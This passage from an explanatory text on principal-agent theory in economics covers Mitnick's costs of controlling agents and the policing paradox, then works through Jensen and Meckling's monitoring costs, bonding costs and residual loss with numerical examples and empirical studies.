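Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart avoided the problem in 1983. For each act, they calculated the cheapest fee schedule that would make the agent prefer that act to every alternative, and then compared the acts. William Rogerson proved in 1985 that the first-order condition is safe to use under two assumptions. Higher output must always be stronger evidence of greater effort, and each extra unit of effort must reduce the chance of falling short of any given output by less than the one before. The agent's expected utility then has a single peak. The second assumption rules out many ordinary cases, and in 1988 Ian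 Jewitt offered alternative conditions that cover more of the usual probability distributions.

### Fifty dollars to save thirty

Ross remarks near the end of his paper that a principal might be able to monitor her agent but find it uneconomic. Mitnick built his theory on that possibility, which he had taken from Alchian's 1965 remark about managers.

If a manager's padded expense claims cost the owner $30 a week, and an audit that would stop them costs $50 a week, she is $20 a week better off tolerating them. Mitnick applied the same calculation to advisers, diplomats and legislators, and counted the costs of instructing, watching and correcting the agent. Perfect agency, in which the agent does exactly what the principal would prefer, is therefore rarely worth pursuing. Jensen and Meckling later called the harm that remains "residual loss".

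Mitnick's own Jeep illustrates the point, according to the University of Pittsburgh. It went back to the dealer 50 times in the year he owned it, and the dealer never returned it with all the work done correctly. Mitnick took it home as long as the remaining faults did not affect safety, because his family needed a car more than a perfect repair.

Ross looked for the best contract between two people, while Mitnick was more interested in the institutions that form around agents who will never be perfect. In Mitnick's summary, these institutions manage the imperfections, cushion their effects, adapt to them or become chronically distorted by them. One reason such institutions form is that they can spread the cost of controlling agents. A $50 audit isn't worthwhile if it only prevents a $30 loss from one manager, but a trade association that could check ten firms' managers for the same $50 would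 save its members $300.

Edward Banfield, a political scientist on Mitnick's dissertation committee, asked at the defence in 1974 whether the theory could explain corruption. He then used it in a 1975 article on why corruption is a regular feature of government.

### Watching the regulators

Policing an agent can also make matters worse. Mitnick (1975), in *The theory of agency*, divided policing into three stages: diverting resources to it, putting a mechanism in place, and the agent's reaction. He applied this to public-interest groups that watch over regulators. Such groups often have to police outward signs of an agent's loyalty because they cannot easily police his service to the public interest. Mitnick concluded that the public may get less of what it wants as a result, which he called the policing "paradox".

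Suppose an agency's inspectors have 1,000 hours a month for visiting factories. A campaign group can't tell how much cleaner they make the air, but it can find out whether they accept lunches from factory owners. The group wins a rule requiring inspectors to record every contact with industry, which takes 200 hours a month. The inspectors stop accepting lunches, but they also carry out a fifth fewer inspections. The public gains only if the lunches were doing more harm than the lost inspections would have prevented.

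The 1975 article shows, independently of Mitnick's 2006 recollections, that he was analysing the costs of control before Jensen and Meckling's paper appeared. He continued this work in *Regulation and the Theory of Agency* (1982), which treats regulation as one kind of agency relationship within a general theory of "acting for".

### The fiduciary norm and the ice cream cone

Some forms of control cost the principal little or nothing. Mitnick identified a fiduciary norm, a social rule that an agent should put the principal's interests ahead of his own, and presented a paper on it to the American Sociological Association in 1975. The norm is supposed to be strongest when the principal depends heavily on the agent. In the University of Pittsburgh's example, hackers shut down a small company's servers over a weekend. Its engineers could easily find other jobs, but they work through the weekend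 because they feel they have no choice. The university describes this as an improvement at no cost to the principal. That is true for one weekend, but it may not be true the next time if the engineers grow tired of being depended on.

An agent who means well may still not know what the principal wants. Mitnick discussed this "ice cream cone problem" with Ross in 1973, in a conversation known only from Mitnick's account. A friend sends you to buy her an ice cream and forgets to name a flavour. If the shop has four flavours and you know nothing about her tastes, you have a one-in-four chance of getting her favourite. Paying you more for a correct choice would not help, because you already want to choose correctly.

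Mitnick looked to social information and institutions for an answer. If six people in ten like vanilla best, buying vanilla raises your chance of choosing the right flavour from 25 to 60 per cent. Letting customers exchange their cones helps more, because your guess then hardly matters. This need not contradict Ross, who treated the problem as one of pure choice. It does not arise in most of his formal model, because the principal there wants only money and uses the fee to guide the agent's choices. It does arise when she pays a flat fee, as in the choice between $100 and the gamble, because an agent with no stake in the result has to know how she feels about risk.

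### What could prove Mitnick wrong

Mitnick's central claim is hard to refute from the principal's behavior alone. If she tolerates misconduct, Mitnick can say that stopping it would have cost too much, and if she stops it, he can say that doing so was worth the cost. Testing the claim requires measuring the costs separately. If the price of the $50 audit fell to $5 and owners everywhere still ignored the $30 of padded expenses, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

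In the 2019 revision of his account, Mitnick writes that the basic logic of agency would lead an organization to keep looking for a better recruit until the search cost more than it gained. He argues that organizations actually prefer less perfect recruits, because they can train and direct them as the organization's needs change. That is plausible, but it makes the preference fit the theory by adding the cost of future adaptation to the calculation, and no evidence could refute a theory that can always add another cost.

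The policing paradox is easier to test, at least in principle. Researchers could compare similar agencies before and after outside groups began to watch them more closely, and see whether visible misconduct fell while results for the public got worse. Mitnick said only that the results *may* get worse, so a single agency that improved under scrutiny would not refute the paradox, but a consistent pattern of improvement largely would.

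If the fiduciary norm is as strong as Mitnick believes, a frightened patient who cannot judge the treatment or go elsewhere should get more selfless care than one who could easily change doctors. This is his best prediction because simple self-interest should produce the opposite result, with agents taking most advantage of the people who depend on them most.

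## Agency costs: monitoring, bonding and residual loss

Mitnick argued that principals put up with some misconduct because stopping it would cost more than it saves. Jensen and Meckling wanted to know how much the problem still costs once owners and managers have done what they can to limit it, and who pays. After they drafted their article in 1973, colleagues accused them of copying Alchian, a Chicago audience disliked it, and the *Bell Journal* rejected it. Gindis reports that Eugene Fama, who had been in the Chicago audience, then sent Jensen an unsolicited acceptance for the *Journal of Financial Economics*. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, counts 137,380 citations of the article on Google Scholar. Only 13 of the 53 economists who won the Nobel Prize between 2000 and 2024 have more citations over their whole careers.

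### Three costs

Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of three things:

1. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to observe and restrain the agent. They cover budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as audits.
2. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee that he won't harm the principal, or that she will receive compensation if he does.
3. Residual loss is the dollar value of what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for her, after both have done all the monitoring and bonding that is worthwhile.

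When an owner ignores $30 of padded expenses because an audit would cost $50, her agency costs are $30, all residual loss. If a $10 audit stopped the padding completely, her agency costs would be $10, all monitoring costs.

Jensen and Meckling, unlike Ross, assume that people have already designed their contracts as well as they can. They then ask what mix of shares and debt a firm will have and how much of the equity its manager will hold. Stulz sees this as the fundamental difference between the two papers, because a theory of who owns firms can be tested against real firms.

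### Selling half the firm

Suppose a founder runs his own firm and spends F on perquisites, which are non-monetary benefits that a manager takes from the firm's resources. Jensen and Meckling mention thick carpets, an unnecessarily large computer and buying supplies from friends. With all sums in thousands of dollars, the firm is worth 1,000 − F and the founder values his perquisites at 20√F, so each additional dollar of perquisites is worth less to him than the one before.

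As sole owner, he maximizes

(1,000 − F) + 20√F

and stops when another dollar of perquisites is worth exactly a dollar to him, which happens when 10/√F = 1. He takes 100, and the firm is worth 900. His enjoyment is worth another 200, which brings his total to 1,100. There is nothing wasteful about this, since he is paying for his own carpets.

Now he sells half the shares to investors who take no part in management, a stake economists call outside equity. A dollar of perquisites now costs him only 50 cents, so he keeps taking them until the value to him of another dollar's worth, 10/√F, falls to 1/2. He takes 400, and the firm is worth 600.

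Jensen and Meckling assume that buyers foresee the change in the founder's conduct, so the buyers pay only 300 for their half. The founder then has 300 in cash and 300 in shares, which means he bears the whole fall of 300 in the firm's value. He gets 200 of extra enjoyment in return, which leaves him 100 worse off than when he owned everything. If the buyers had expected him to behave as he did before, they would have paid 450 and lost 150. He would have ended up with 450 in cash, 300 in shares and 400 in enjoyment, or 1,150 altogether.

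Jensen and Meckling call the 300 the gross agency cost and the 100 the net agency cost. They define residual loss as a loss to the principal, which here means the outside shareholders. But these shareholders pay a lower price for their shares, so the loss falls on the founder, who is about to become their agent.

He will sell only if he has a use for the cash that is worth more than 100 to him. He might want to spread his wealth over several investments, or to pay for a project he could not otherwise afford. Agency costs also limit how far he expands. Suppose a slightly larger plant would add 2 to his wealth after paying for itself, but selling shares to finance it would lead him to take 6 more in perquisites worth only 3 to him. He would lose 1 overall, so he doesn't build it, although a sole owner with enough cash would.

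Perks such as carpets make the arithmetic easy, but Jensen and Meckling doubted that they were the main problem. They thought the bigger problem was probably that a manager with a small stake would stop looking for profitable new ventures, because finding them and learning to run them is hard work.

### Paying to be watched

If the shareholders spend 30 on monitoring and so limit the founder's perquisites to 225, the firm is worth 745 after that expense. Gross agency costs are 155, of which 30 is monitoring and 125 is residual loss. The founder has 745 in cash and shares, plus perquisites he values at 300, so his net loss falls from 100 to 55. He will agree to the monitoring before he sells because the buyers will then pay more for their shares.

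It makes no difference which side pays, since the price adjusts either way, but it does matter which side can do the job for less. Outside shareholders may want detailed accounts, and the founder probably collects most of the figures already to run the business. If he can supply them, with an independent auditor to vouch for them, for 20 instead of 30, and they restrain him equally well, his net loss falls to 45. This is how Jensen and Meckling explain why managers hire auditors voluntarily. Other bonds can cost more than they seem to, because a founder who gives up the right to make large purchases can't waste money on them but may also miss a bargain.

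The founder still has reason to limit how closely the shareholders monitor him. Suppose they could hold him to the 100 he took as sole owner by spending 80 on monitoring. Their half of the firm would be worth 450, or 370 after that cost. Under the milder arrangement, their half is worth 387.5, or 357.5 after they spend 30. Once they own the shares, they would therefore choose the stricter monitoring, which would leave him worse off.

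| Arrangement | Perquisites | Monitoring | Firm's value | Founder's total | Gross agency cost | Net agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 100 | 0 | 900 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Half sold, no monitoring | 400 | 0 | 600 | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Half sold, mild monitoring | 225 | 30 | 745 | 1,045 | 155 | 55 |
| Half sold, strict monitoring | 100 | 80 | 820 | 1,020 | 80 | 80 |

After the founder sells shares, strict monitoring gives the lowest gross agency cost and the most valuable firm, but he prefers mild monitoring because it lets him keep more of his perquisites. Jensen and Meckling therefore say that he minimizes the net cost, so nobody in the model is trying to reduce the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. They add that the contract must state clearly how far the shareholders may go in monitoring him, because he may refuse to allow any monitoring if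 it is too vague.

### Gambling with the lenders' money

A founder who needs money could avoid outside shareholders by borrowing and keeping all the shares. Jensen and Meckling asked why so few large companies are financed this way, with one person owning all the equity and lenders supplying almost everything else. They answered that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm in which the owner had invested $10,000, because he could lose only that small stake, like a poker player betting borrowed money.

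Suppose a firm owes 80 and must choose between two projects that cost the same. One pays a sure 100. The other has an even chance of paying 180 or nothing, so it pays 90 on average.

| | Sure project | Gamble (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders receive | 80 | 40 |
| Owner keeps | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

The owner prefers the gamble. He gains 30 and the lenders lose 40, a net loss of 10. If the lenders expect this and care only about the average payoff, they will lend only 40 in return for a promise to repay 80. The owner then has 40 in cash and shares worth 50, so he bears the loss of 10 himself.

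The borrower would pay up to 10 to convince the lenders that he'll choose the sure project. If a binding guarantee costs him 6 and a loan condition costs the lenders 4 to monitor, he should offer the condition, since they will charge him for the monitoring and it costs less than the guarantee. Jensen and Meckling point out that real loan contracts often restrict dividends and further borrowing. But conditions strict enough to rule out every gamble would practically require the lenders to run the company.

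Debt can also stop a firm from making good investments, as Stewart Myers showed in work that Jensen and Meckling cite. If a firm owes 80 and its assets are worth 50, its owner won't put in another 20 to raise their value by 30, because the lenders would get the whole increase.

Jensen and Meckling count bankruptcy costs as another agency cost of debt, though they doubt that these costs explain much. They cite Warner's study of 11 railroad bankruptcies between 1930 and 1955, in which legal and other professional fees averaged 2.5 per cent of the firm's value three years earlier. That figure leaves out managers' time and lost customers. For example, a computer maker close to bankruptcy may struggle to sell machines because buyers worry about who will maintain them.

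Firms borrow despite the agency costs of debt, partly because debt lets the founder keep a larger share of the equity and so bear more of the cost of his own perquisites. As Stulz explains, earlier theories had relied on the tax advantage of debt and could not explain why firms would borrow without it. In Jensen and Meckling's model, the founder borrows until another dollar of debt would add as much to agency costs as another dollar of outside equity. Jensen and Meckling expected restaurants and bars, where a manager can easily steal or idle, to have a single owner who borrows any outside capital the business needs. They expected conglomerates, which can easily switch to riskier businesses, to borrow less. They admitted that the shapes of the cost curves behind these predictions had to be determined empirically.

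They also noticed that the manager would not be tempted to gamble if he held the same fraction of the debt as of the shares. With half of each, he would get 50 from the sure project and only 45 from the gamble. The idea arose after their colleague David Henderson asked why their analysis left out debt held by the manager. Large companies did not seem to use the arrangement. Jensen and Meckling suggested this was partly because a salary already resembles debt, since a manager may lose it if the firm fails, but they couldn't say how much debt it was equivalent to.

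### Free iron ore

In the example, the firm is worth 900 under a sole owner and 745 with its shares divided. Jensen and Meckling argue that calling the divided firm badly organized for this reason is like calling an economy inefficient because iron ore isn't free. Demsetz had named this mistake the "Nirvana" approach, which compares a real arrangement with an unattainable ideal. The founder can't keep all the shares and also have the cash from selling some. He bears the agency costs, so he will keep them as low as he can and sell only if the cash is worth more to him than those costs.

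A positive agency cost doesn't prove inefficiency, any more than a positive wage bill does. Jensen and Meckling say that proving inefficiency would require a feasible alternative that yields a net gain, and that a critic who found one would have to explain why it had not already replaced the corporation. Their stronger claim, that the arrangement actually is efficient, depends on further assumptions. They assume from the start that people solve their contracting problems, which makes an efficient outcome unsurprising. They also assume that buyers foresee the manager's conduct, that there is a single financing decision, and that the founder sells the shares himself.

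If buyers are too optimistic, the founder can profit from a wasteful sale. In the example, if buyers paid 450, he would end up with 1,150 instead of 1,100, so he would sell even if he had no use for the cash. He would gain 50 and they would lose 150. *Agency Costs, Mispricing, and Ownership Structure* looks for this among Japanese companies that listed shares in their subsidiaries. Minority shareholders did poorly after the listing where the parent had more scope to exploit them, and parents often bought the subsidiaries back at large discounts to their value when listed. Jensen later gave up the assumption that shares are always correctly priced. Stulz describes a 2005 paper in which Jensen argued that managers of overvalued companies may manipulate earnings and damage the business to keep the price up.

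A second sale of shares can hurt the first buyers even when the new buyers pay a fair price. Suppose that, with no monitoring, the founder later sells another tenth of the firm and keeps 40 per cent. He now takes 625 in perquisites, which leaves the firm worth 375, so the new buyers pay 37.5. The first buyers paid 300 for their half, which is now worth 187.5. They have lost 112.5, while the founder is only 12.5 worse off after counting his extra enjoyment of perquisites. He bears the full cost only if the first buyers allowed for the later sale when they bought. Jensen and Meckling expected reputation to help, because a founder who treats investors badly will pay more for capital next time, but they conceded that it helps less as he nears the end of his career.

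The last premise fails in most large companies, where the managers did not found the firm or sell its shares and so never accepted a lower price because of their perquisites. The founder may have done so decades ago, but he is no longer there to keep the costs down. Stulz cites Jensen and Kevin Murphy's 1990 finding that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, which means that an executive who wastes shareholders' money bears very little of the loss. Jensen and Meckling called the omission of such companies one of the most serious limitations of their analysis and promised a further paper. According to Stulz, they never wrote it, although Jensen took up the question with Fama in 1983 and gave the board of directors the main role in controlling managers.

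Jensen also came close to supplying the critic's feasible alternative. In the 1980s he argued that oil companies were wasting their large cash flows on acquisitions in unrelated industries. A company with that much cash doesn't need to sell shares, so its managers don't face buyers who mark down the price. He thought slow-growing companies of this kind would often do better after a leveraged buyout, in which a small group of investors buys the company mostly with borrowed money and gives the managers a large stake. He also cited evidence that shareholders in acquired companies gained about 30 per cent on average. Stulz adds that some buyers lost heavily, but that takeovers generally created value for buyers and sellers combined.

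Jensen and Meckling listed the sale of the firm among the limits on managers, so a defender of their 1976 argument could answer that takeovers are part of the system. That answer is fair where takeovers are free to happen. But several American states passed laws to help companies resist them, and a manager protected by such a law can keep wasting money that a feasible change of ownership would save.

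### Measuring the costs

Researchers can't observe what a company with outside shareholders would be worth without them. In *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure*, Ang, Cole and Lin (2000) therefore compared other firms with those whose manager owned all the shares, which they treated as having no agency costs of equity. Their sample was 1,708 small American corporations from a Federal Reserve survey. Agency costs were significantly higher when an outsider managed the firm. They were also higher when the manager owned a smaller share and when there were more shareholders who were not managers. Monitoring by banks was associated with lower agency costs, though the link was weaker.

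Jensen and Meckling's theory implies the first two results. The third fits Alchian and Demsetz's worry that when a firm has many owners, each has little reason to pay attention. The baseline is imperfect, however, because even a sole shareholder has some reason to overspend on perquisites if the firm has risky debt. Jensen and Meckling explain in a footnote that part of the loss then falls on the lenders. If the sole owners in the sample had borrowed heavily, the comparison would understate agency costs elsewhere. The correlation also doesn't show that a larger stake makes managers more careful, since careful managers may be more willing to put their own money into the firm.

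*Ownership and Performance in Close Corporations* tries to establish cause with a natural experiment, in which something other than the firm's performance determines who owns it. Close corporations have few shareholders, and the study compares those in which one shareholder can act alone with those in which shareholders must agree. In two samples, firms with shared control reported returns on assets 4 to 12 percentage points higher. *Vertical and Horizontal Agency Problems in Private Firms* calls this conflict between controlling and minority shareholders horizontal, and the one between owners and hired managers vertical. Jensen and Meckling's founder is involved in both, since he manages the firm and is its largest shareholder.

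Jensen and Meckling's question to their critics applies here: if sharing control is so profitable, why haven't founders already done it? Founders may have misjudged the benefit, which would count against the efficiency claim. But they may also value running the firm as they like, just as the founder in the example prefers mild to strict monitoring even though the firm is worth 75 less under mild monitoring. Returns on assets can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because they don't include the founder's enjoyment of running the firm.

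Separating the three costs is harder still. *Agency Cost and Financial Performance of Listed Firms in Nigeria* (Muritala, Ariyibi and colleagues, 2025) relates return on equity to three measures: asset utilization for monitoring costs, audit fees for what it calls contracting costs, and the operating ratio for bonding costs. These measures fit the 1976 definitions badly. Low asset utilization, such as a half-empty warehouse, is closer to a residual loss that monitoring failed to prevent than to money spent on monitoring. An audit fee is a monitoring cost if the shareholders pay for the audit and a bonding cost if the manager offers it to reassure them, but the accounts may show the same fee in both cases.
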